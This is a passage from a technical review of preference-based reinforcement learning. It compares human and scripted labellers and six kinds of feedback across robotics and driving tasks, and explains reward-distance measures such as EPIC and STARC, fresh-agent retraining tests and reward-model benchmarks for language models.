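In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels usually worked about as well as scripted ones in Atari, or slightly worse. The most thorough comparison since then is *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* by Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), who trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. In each of ten rounds of feedback, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips, and the majority answer became the label. A second set of agents learned from an oracle. The table shows both sets' returns as a fraction of those of an agent trained on the true reward at the same stage, averaged over ten seeds.

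| Task | People, first 190,000 steps | Oracle, first 190,000 steps | People, next 310,000 steps | Oracle, next 310,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

For the first 190,000 steps, the source of the labels made almost no difference. After that, the agents trained on human labels fell behind, especially in standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the target. That may be right, but the gap also opened when the last round of feedback ended. The agent then kept optimising the reward model with no new labels to correct it, the same condition under which the Atari reward models failed.

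The labellers did not become confused either. Their agreement with one another rose from poor in the first round to moderate in the last, even as their agent fell further behind on the true reward. They may simply share a standard that differs from that reward. There is some evidence for this in one of the agents trained on human labels, which learned to run although people had asked it to walk.

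Human labels did better in the first round. All the agents had behaved identically until then, so people and the oracle judged the same clips. After 20,000 further steps of training, the agents taught by people scored 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 in standing, walking and running, against 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 for those taught by the oracle. People and the oracle gave the same label for only 58% to 75% of the pairs. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the advantage to people's use of ties. Early clips show a robot flailing on the ground, and people often called two such clips equal, while the oracle always picked a winner. This explanation is consistent with the success of B-Pref's Equal teacher on Quadruped.

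When Metcalf and colleagues trained on only the 100 pairs on which people agreed most, the scores for standing and walking fell to 0.55 and 0.56, well below those for a random 100. The score for running rose slightly, to 1.08.

Offline studies can make it easier to compare teachers because every method uses the same recordings. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents VOTP, a method that starts from ten labelled pairs of clips. VOTP uses a neural network trained on videos of everyday human activity to measure how closely unlabelled clips resemble the labelled ones, then uses those similarities to label up to 50,000 more pairs. For the walking and hopping robots, the human labels came from a collection that Kim and colleagues published in 2023 with Preference Transformer, a reward model that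 takes the earlier steps of a clip into account. Four people with no background in robotics labelled the Meta-World clips. The last column gives the score of an agent trained with zero reward.

| Dataset | Scripted labels | Human labels | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium-expert | 105.7 ± 6.0 | 109.3 ± 1.7 | 53.6 |
| Walker2d-medium-replay | 66.3 ± 5.6 | 59.4 ± 8.8 | 19.4 |
| Walker2d-medium-expert | 108.1 ± 2.2 | 90.8 ± 7.0 | 100.7 |
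| Door Open | 84.0 ± 8.4 | 85.6 ± 8.6 | 59.6 |
| Drawer Open | 71.2 ± 11.7 | 70.4 ± 6.5 | 61.0 |

Luu and colleagues report that the average over seven datasets fell only from 78.6 to 75.5. Most of the fall comes from Walker2d-medium-expert, which lost 17.3 points. The average of four others fell by 0.6. The remaining two, Plate Slide and Sweep Into, are listed with the same scripted score and the same spread, so at least one of those entries may be a copying error.

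On Walker2d-medium-expert, the human labels also did worse than zero reward. The scripted labels beat zero reward by only about 7 points, so this dataset could show harm from a teacher much more easily than benefit. With ten labels, a single unusual answer is a tenth of the evidence, and VOTP then spreads it to thousands of other pairs. The result shows the risk of using very few labels more than it measures how people differ from scripts.

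The comparison leaves out Hopper-medium-replay. Luu and colleagues used only human labels for this dataset because they found that scripted ones did not work with any of the rival methods, even in large numbers. This is hard to reconcile with their main results, in which a reward model trained on about 10,000 scripted labels and ten human ones scored 91.3, slightly more than the 87.5 obtained with the true reward.

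The comparisons described earlier also gave mixed results. In Uni-RLHF, human labels clearly helped in only one of the five Atari games. In the *PAWS* study, success rates with human labels were lower in one task and higher in another, though the recordings had also changed. Subtracting a fixed amount for human error therefore cannot correct scripted results.

### The case for scripted teachers

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues say researchers so often use synthetic feedback because user studies are costly and complex. Metcalf and colleagues collected about 280,000 judgements to test one method on three versions of one robot, which would take 370 hours at the Atari labellers' pace. In B-Pref, a single PEBBLE run in Meta-World uses 10,000 or 20,000 comparisons, so ten runs with one teacher would take a person at least 133 hours at that pace. Collections such as Uni-RLHF reduce the labelling needed,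 because anyone can reuse the labels to test a new offline method. They don't help with a method that learns as it plays, since each run produces new clips that nobody has labelled.

Scripted teachers also make experiments repeatable. Researchers can rerun a test years later with the same teacher, or change only one of its weaknesses and attribute any difference in the results to that change. They can also count errors, because they know the right answer to every question. With people, they would have to guess whether a surprising answer was a slip, a misunderstanding or a real preference. Despite the gap they found, Metcalf and colleagues consider scripted teachers good enough for developing methods and testing which parts of those methods matter.

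A scripted teacher can be adequate for benchmarking if it ranks methods in the same order as human labels would, even if every method scores lower with human labels. Metcalf and colleagues trained only one preference method, and Luu and colleagues compared human with scripted labels only for VOTP. Their results therefore show how one method's score changes with the teacher, but not whether another method would have scored higher. Testing that would require running several methods on the same human labels and the same scripted ones, then comparing the two rankings. This could be done offline with public collections of human labels, without new labellers.

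## Do the suites agree on which kind of feedback works best?

A scripted teacher with access to the true reward and a trained expert can compare clips, rate behaviour, demonstrate a task or correct a failed attempt. Metz and colleagues used such teachers to compare six kinds of feedback on ten tasks from three suites. Descriptions, which put a value on one kind of situation, usually produced the best agents, but demonstrations did better in one task. *MAVRL* compared four kinds on six smaller problems, and each came first on at least one. Comparisons, the field's usual choice, had no general advantage in either study.

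### Six kinds of feedback from one reward

The ten tasks are six MuJoCo robots (HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Swimmer, Ant, Hopper and Humanoid), Sweep Into from Meta-World, and the Merge, Highway and Roundabout driving tasks from highway-env. For each task, Metz and colleagues trained five experts and kept the best four. They recorded 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps from checkpoints saved during training, so the recordings range from clumsy to skilled. A program then produced the feedback:

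| Feedback | What a person would do | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Score a segment from 1 to 10 | Sorts segments into ten equal bands by discounted return |
| Comparison | Pick the better of two segments | Picks the higher discounted return and skips pairs that are nearly equal |
| Demonstration | Show how to do the task | Resets the simulator to a recorded state and keeps the best of four experts' attempts |
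| Correction | Improve on a particular attempt | Pairs the original segment with the expert's better one |
| Description | Say how good situations like this one are | Groups similar steps into 10,000 clusters and gives each cluster's average true reward |
| Descriptive preference | Say which of two kinds of situation is better | Picks the cluster with the higher average reward |

The reward model learns from ratings and descriptions by regression, which penalises the squared difference between its prediction and the teacher's number. It learns from the other four kinds with the Bradley-Terry loss, which trains it to score a demonstration above random behaviour and a correction above the attempt it corrects. The researchers then froze the reward model and trained a new agent on it. They repeated this with five datasets and five seeds.

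Discounting puts ratings and comparisons at a disadvantage in the driving tasks. The program discounts rewards within a segment at the rate used to train the expert, which for driving was $\gamma = 0.8$. The first 10 steps of a 50-step segment therefore carry 89% of the weight, and a crash on the 20th step counts for about 1.4% of its full value. The reward model adds up its predictions without discounting, so it has to fit labels that late crashes barely affect. (B-Pref's short-memory teacher has the opposite bias, towards the end of a clip.) Descriptions avoid the problem because they use the reward of single steps.

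### Results by task

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally performed best. In three of the ten tasks, at least one kind of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. The table gives the five experts' average return and the most informative result for each MuJoCo task.

| Task | Experts' average return | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,186 | Averaging all six reward models did as well as the best single kind |
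| Walker2d | 4,353 | Averaging did no better than a typical single kind |
| Swimmer | 330 | Demonstrations came first, but every kind fell well short of the true reward |
| Ant | 4,030 | Every kind fell well short, although the learned rewards correlated closely with the true one |
| Hopper | 3,294 | Agents coped fairly well with noisy labels |
| Humanoid | 5,818 | Agents came close to the experts, although the learned rewards correlated poorly with the true one |

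The experts are an uneven standard. In Walker2d, the five scored between 3,098 and 5,860, so an agent could match the lowest-scoring expert and still have little more than half the score of the highest.

The study provides less evidence from Meta-World and highway-env than from MuJoCo. The reward models' errors varied more in those two suites, and the analysis of how closely learned rewards match the true one covers only the MuJoCo tasks. The project page of Metz and colleagues lists Atari among the environments their software supports, but the published results include no Atari games. This is a serious gap because earlier researchers found the largest differences between kinds of feedback in Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, comparisons alone achieved nothing and demonstrations were essential.

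### Do descriptions win because of how they are simulated?

A simulated description gives the reward model nearly the true reward. The 10,000 segments contain up to 500,000 steps, which are grouped into 10,000 clusters of about 50 similar steps each. The model receives the average state, action and true reward of each cluster, and only has to interpolate between these points. By contrast, a rating is one of ten numbers for a whole segment, and the model has to infer which of the 50 steps account for it. A comparison conveys at most one bit about as many as 100 steps.

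The amount of information can't be the whole explanation, though, because descriptive preferences also convey only one bit each and did about as well as descriptions. In both, the label refers to a single averaged step, so the reward model doesn't have to divide credit among 50 steps.

An early trial by Metz and colleagues suggests that much of the advantage does come from labelling steps one at a time. On HalfCheetah, they gave every kind of feedback on single steps instead of segments. When they averaged several reward models, comparisons and descriptions both produced agents as good as one trained on the true reward. The trial covered only one task and four runs.

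Labelling single steps has a drawback, since the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues needed many more comparisons of single frames than of clips. That hardly matters with 10,000 labels, but it might with fewer. When Metz and colleagues reduced the number of labels, comparisons held up relatively well, while ratings and descriptions became noticeably less effective. The test was somewhat unfair to descriptions, because the researchers sampled the existing clusters at random, whereas a real teacher giving fewer descriptions would use broader clusters that still covered everything.

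People would probably also struggle to give this kind of feedback. The centre of a cluster is a list of average joint angles, speeds and torques, which may not match any pose the robot ever took. Metz and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and point to earlier work in which people ranked clusters of states with visual help. Until someone tries such rankings on these tasks, the success of descriptions mainly shows that a network can copy a reward function from 10,000 samples.

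### Noisy labels and combined rewards

Metz and colleagues imitated human error by adding random noise to the rewards the program uses to produce its labels. The noise changes a comparison only if it reverses the order of the two returns, so most errors occur in pairs with similar returns. For demonstrations, they added noise directly to the recorded states and actions without rerunning the simulator.

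More noise generally made the learned rewards less like the true one, affecting ratings and comparisons most and descriptions least. The agents' performance was often unaffected, even when their reward models had become much less accurate. Moderate noise sometimes improved performance, particularly with corrections. The researchers suggest that this noise stops the reward model from learning tiny differences between nearly identical segments, much as B-Pref's Equal teacher does by declaring ties.

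These results don't show which kind of feedback would suffer most from real mistakes. The study uses the same noise setting for all six kinds, but a two-point shift in a rating and a distortion in a recorded joint angle have no common unit. Answering the question would require measuring how often people make mistakes in each kind of feedback, which the researchers recommend as future work.

They also tried combining all six kinds by rescaling each reward model's predictions and averaging them. As the table shows, this worked in HalfCheetah and not in Walker2d. A second version gave more weight to the models that were more certain:

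$$\hat r = \frac{\sum_i \hat r_i/\sigma_i}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i},$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the prediction from one kind of feedback and $\sigma_i$ its uncertainty. Suppose one model predicts +1 with an uncertainty of 0.5 and another predicts −1 with an uncertainty of 0.1. The weights are 2 and 10, so the combined reward is $(2-10)/12 \approx -0.67$. If the second model is confidently wrong, the formula makes matters worse, and the researchers suspect that their uncertainties were poorly calibrated.

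In the single-step trial, every pair of feedback types that excluded corrections did better than either type alone. Adding corrections, the weakest type in that trial, lowered the scores.

### A different method on different tasks

*MAVRL* (2026), which shares three researchers with the 2025 study, learns one reward from all the feedback together instead of averaging finished reward models. A neural network estimates the reward for each step and how uncertain that estimate is. Each kind of feedback has its own formula for how probable that feedback would be under a given reward, and the network is trained to find rewards that make all the feedback probable at once, so researchers don't have to decide how many comparisons a demonstration should count for.

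Three of the formulas cover comparisons, demonstrations and ratings on a five-point scale. The fourth covers stops, where a supervisor interrupts the agent. The probability of a stop rises with the agent's recent mistakes:

$$h_\tau = 1 - \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \rho^{\,\tau-t}\,\Delta_t\Big).$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the return lost by taking the action at step $t$ instead of the best one, $\lambda$ is the supervisor's strictness, and $\rho$ sets how quickly the supervisor forgets mistakes. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the supervisor immediately stops the agent 63% of the time after a mistake that loses 1 point of return. If the supervisor lets the mistake pass and the next action is perfect, the chance of a stop falls to 10%.

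The six tasks do not overlap with the earlier ten. Three are small grid worlds, with a cliff, a trap or a single distant reward. The others are CartPole, Acrobot (swinging up a two-jointed pendulum) and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft). The scores in the table are averaged over ten runs and scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 100.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four | All four, smaller budget |
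|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 | 61.9 |
| Grid with one reward | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 52.9 |
| Grid with trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 | 112.4 |

The high scores in the column for all four may not come from combining feedback, because those agents also had more of it. In the grid worlds, they learned from 385 items (64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration), while the agents in the first column had only the 64 comparisons. For the last column, the researchers fixed the total at 64 items, or 256 in LunarLander, and the advantage in the grid worlds disappeared. In the same fixed-budget test, agents with 64 comparisons alone scored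 59.0, 70.0 and 74.5, so the mixture was clearly worse in two grids and about equal in the third. A well-chosen pair could still do much better. Demonstrations with ratings scored 99.1 in the cliff grid and 88.2 in the grid with one reward.

Even this budget is only roughly equal, because it counts a demonstration of a whole attempt at the task as one item, the same as a single comparison. The researchers also searched 125 to 200 configurations for each combination and chose the one with the highest true return, which isn't possible without a programmed reward.

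The two studies' results seem to conflict on how well demonstrations tolerate errors. In the 2025 study, noise affected demonstrations less than it affected ratings or comparisons. In *MAVRL*, agents given all four kinds of feedback kept at least 90% of their score in every grid when the comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted. When the demonstrations were corrupted, they kept only 38% in the cliff grid and 50% in the grid with one reward. The likely reason is that the methods assume different things about the demonstrator. Metz and colleagues train the reward model only to rank demonstrations above random behaviour, which is reasonable even for a mediocre demonstrator. The method in *MAVRL* treats each action as nearly optimal, but the corrupted demonstrations came from an almost random player. A ranking of feedback kinds therefore partly reflects these assumptions.

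### High correlation, poor agent

Metz and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true reward on a separate set of recorded behaviour, and found that the correlation between them was a poor guide to how well the agent would perform. Rewards learned from most kinds of feedback correlated closely with the true one. Those learned from demonstrations and corrections did not, because these reflect what an expert does rather than the reward itself.

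Ant and Humanoid are the clearest cases. In Ant, the learned rewards followed the true reward closely over a sequence of steps, but the agents performed well below expert level. In Humanoid, the correlations were lower than in the other MuJoCo tasks, especially for demonstrations, but the agents nearly matched the experts.

Part of the difference may come from the tasks. Gymnasium's Humanoid gives 5 points for every upright step, so standing still for 1,000 steps would score about 5,000, which is 86% of the experts' average. Ant gives 1 point per step, so standing still scores only about a quarter of the expert average. The Humanoid episode also ends when the robot falls, so a constant reward of +1 per step would rank a 50-step demonstration above random behaviour that falls after 20 steps. A reward model could therefore fit the demonstrations without learning anything about walking. The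 trivial-reward check described earlier would show how much of the Humanoid result this explains.

The failure on Ant must have another cause. The agent may have reached situations unlike those in the recordings, as in the Reacher experiment by Tien and colleagues. Metz and colleagues warn that their rewards are well defined only for behaviour in the datasets.

Correlation can also be low for a reward that would train a perfect agent, because very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour.

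### EPIC: comparing rewards without training an agent

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, developed a measure called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) that ignores such harmless differences. It relies on a 1999 result about potential shaping, which assigns every state $s$ a fixed value $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a long episode, these additions cancel out except for a term that depends on the starting state, which the agent cannot change, so the best policy stays the same.

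In this example, an agent can be in a hall or a goal room and can stay or move at every step, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The true reward is 1 for each step that ends in the goal room. The disguised reward below is the true reward after shaping, with $\Phi = -10$ for the goal room and 0 for the hall. The faulty reward is given only for entering the goal room.

| Step | True reward | Disguised reward | Faulty reward |
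|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter the goal room | 1 | −8 | 1 |
| Leave the goal room | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Stay in the goal room | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The agent behaves perfectly under the disguised reward, even though that reward punishes it for entering the goal room and rewards it for leaving. From the hall, entering and staying is worth $-8 + 2 \times 0.9/(1-0.9) = 10$, more than any other plan. Under the faulty reward, the agent goes in and out forever and collects about half the true return available. Yet plain correlation wrongly ranks the faulty reward higher. Over the four steps, its correlation with the true reward is +0.58, compared with −0.62 for the disguised reward.

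EPIC compares two rewards as follows:

1. Choose which states, actions and steps to include, and how often each occurs. Here, all four steps count equally.
2. Remove the shaping. For each step, add $\gamma$ times the average reward for steps that start where this one ends, subtract the average reward for steps that start where this one starts, and subtract $\gamma$ times the overall average.
3. Calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of corrected rewards.
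4. Convert it to a distance, $D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Under the disguised reward, steps from the hall average −4, steps from the goal room average 6, and all steps average 1. The corrected reward for entering the goal room is $-8 + 0.9 \times 6 - (-4) - 0.9 \times 1 = 0.5$. The other corrected rewards are −0.5 for staying in the hall, −0.5 for leaving the goal room and 0.5 for staying in it. The true reward gives the same four numbers after correction, so the distance between the two rewards is 0. The corrected faulty reward has a correlation of 0.10 with the corrected true reward, which gives a distance of 0.67. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes this distance as one that shifting, scaling or shaping a reward cannot change.

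Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a point must go around a wall. They learned rewards in four ways, including two versions of the adversarial method AIRL, and designed a fifth reward, Mirage, to make EPIC give a misleading result. Mirage equals the true reward except at one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

| Reward | EPIC distance | True return of a new agent | True return of the agent trained alongside the reward |
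|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | – |
| Regression on true rewards | 0.03 | −5.5 | – |
| Comparisons | 0.06 | −5.6 | – |
| AIRL, states only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −5.4 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.89 | −30.7 | −5.1 |
| Mirage | 0.40 | −30.4 | – |

Agents did well when trained on rewards a small EPIC distance from the true reward and badly when the distance was large, including in a maze with the wall in a different place. But these distances come from a mixture of random and expert movement. With expert movement alone, the distance between Mirage and the true reward was practically zero, because the expert never goes near the remote spot. EPIC can only compare rewards in the situations covered by the movement data chosen for it.

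### How much a distance can predict

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much return an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward. The guarantee is weak at the distances learned rewards usually have. In its simplest form, the loss is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert}{1-\gamma}\,D,$$

where $\lVert R\rVert$ is the typical size of the true reward and $K$, which is never below 1, grows when the chosen steps differ from those the agent will take. If every reward is +1 or −1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, returns lie between −100 and 100, so no agent can lose more than 200. The formula gives at least $1{,}600\,D$, which is below 200 only when $D$ is below 0.125.

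The EPIC distances that *MAVRL* reports for its grid worlds are far above that. With the larger budgets, the best reward had a distance of 0.38. In the cliff grid, rewards learned from ratings and from stops were both 0.593 from the true reward, but their agents scored 41 and 84. The combined reward scored a perfect 100 at a distance of 0.481, a correlation of only 0.54. So an agent can do perfectly in the test environment with a reward that is wrong in many places, as the humanoid robots did. A high EPIC distance may still be a useful warning that the reward could fail elsewhere.

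Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue that EPIC partly measures the wrong thing because it ignores how the environment works. If a learned reward is badly wrong only about a step that can never happen, the error increases the EPIC distance but harms no agent. STARC measures remove shaping and average the reward over the states each action can lead to. Skalse and colleagues prove that the resulting distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst possible loss, so a large distance is also evidence of real harm. EPIC gives no such lower bound.

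Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss, a moderate improvement over 0.778 for EPIC. The distance is difficult to estimate in larger tasks. In Reacher, the robot-arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9 when it should have been 0. Worse rewards did get higher estimates, but the values meant little on their own.

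### Training a fresh agent

When researchers report only the agent that trained alongside the reward model, their results don't show how well the learned reward trains a new agent. In the AIRL results above, the original agents nearly matched the agent trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on the finished rewards did about five times worse.

McKinney and colleagues studied when this happens. On HalfCheetah, they collected 2,000 comparisons while training an agent, then froze the reward model and trained five new agents on it. They did this ten times for each setting. The settings differed in how long the original agent trained between rounds of questions, which brought its total training to between 1 million and 8 million steps. More training improved the original agent but made the new agents worse.

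The recordings suggest why. An agent that practises a lot soon runs well, so nearly all its clips show good running and the teacher seldom compares bad behaviour with mediocre behaviour. A new agent starts out flailing, and a reward model trained on those clips has learned little about which changes from there are improvements. When the agent practises less, its clips cover the whole range from bad to good.

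In a grid world with an inner and an outer room, a single reward model gave falsely high rewards in places the original agent rarely visited, and some new agents scored close to zero. Averaging five models removed most of these errors, and every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents' scores hardly changed, so the usual test would have shown no benefit from averaging.

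EPIC and the fresh-agent test don't always agree. In a simpler grid, McKinney and colleagues found that the EPIC distance grew with longer training, while new agents did as well as before. The length of the retraining matters too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired rewards with human-style feedback, and agents retrained on them performed near-optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But the glucose agent performed worse when it was trained for much longer than during the repair. They advise retraining for the same number of steps as in the repair, but a reward that works only for a limited amount of training does not fully capture the goal.

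The results of Metz and colleagues come from new agents, so they are stronger evidence about the rewards than most published scores. Their recordings also cover every stage of training, and new agents did best on HalfCheetah under that condition. The same kinds of feedback might rank differently if the clips came from the agent's own training.

### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem with benchmarks that test whether a reward model gives the highest score to the best of several stored answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores on the first such benchmark, RewardBench, went with worse results after training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that the relationship between scores and results depends on how developers use the reward model. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes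 several answers and the reward model picks one. Reward models with high benchmark scores did well at this, even if they were built from a different model than the one they were judging or had learned from different kinds of prompts. In training with PPO, where the language model changes to earn more reward, these mismatched reward models did worse. Among six well-matched ones, benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, but results after training differed by less than 3 points. Similarly, in Ant, a reward model that was accurate on recorded behaviour still trained a poor agent. For language models, though, the mismatch between the reward model and the model in training seems to be a large part of the cause.
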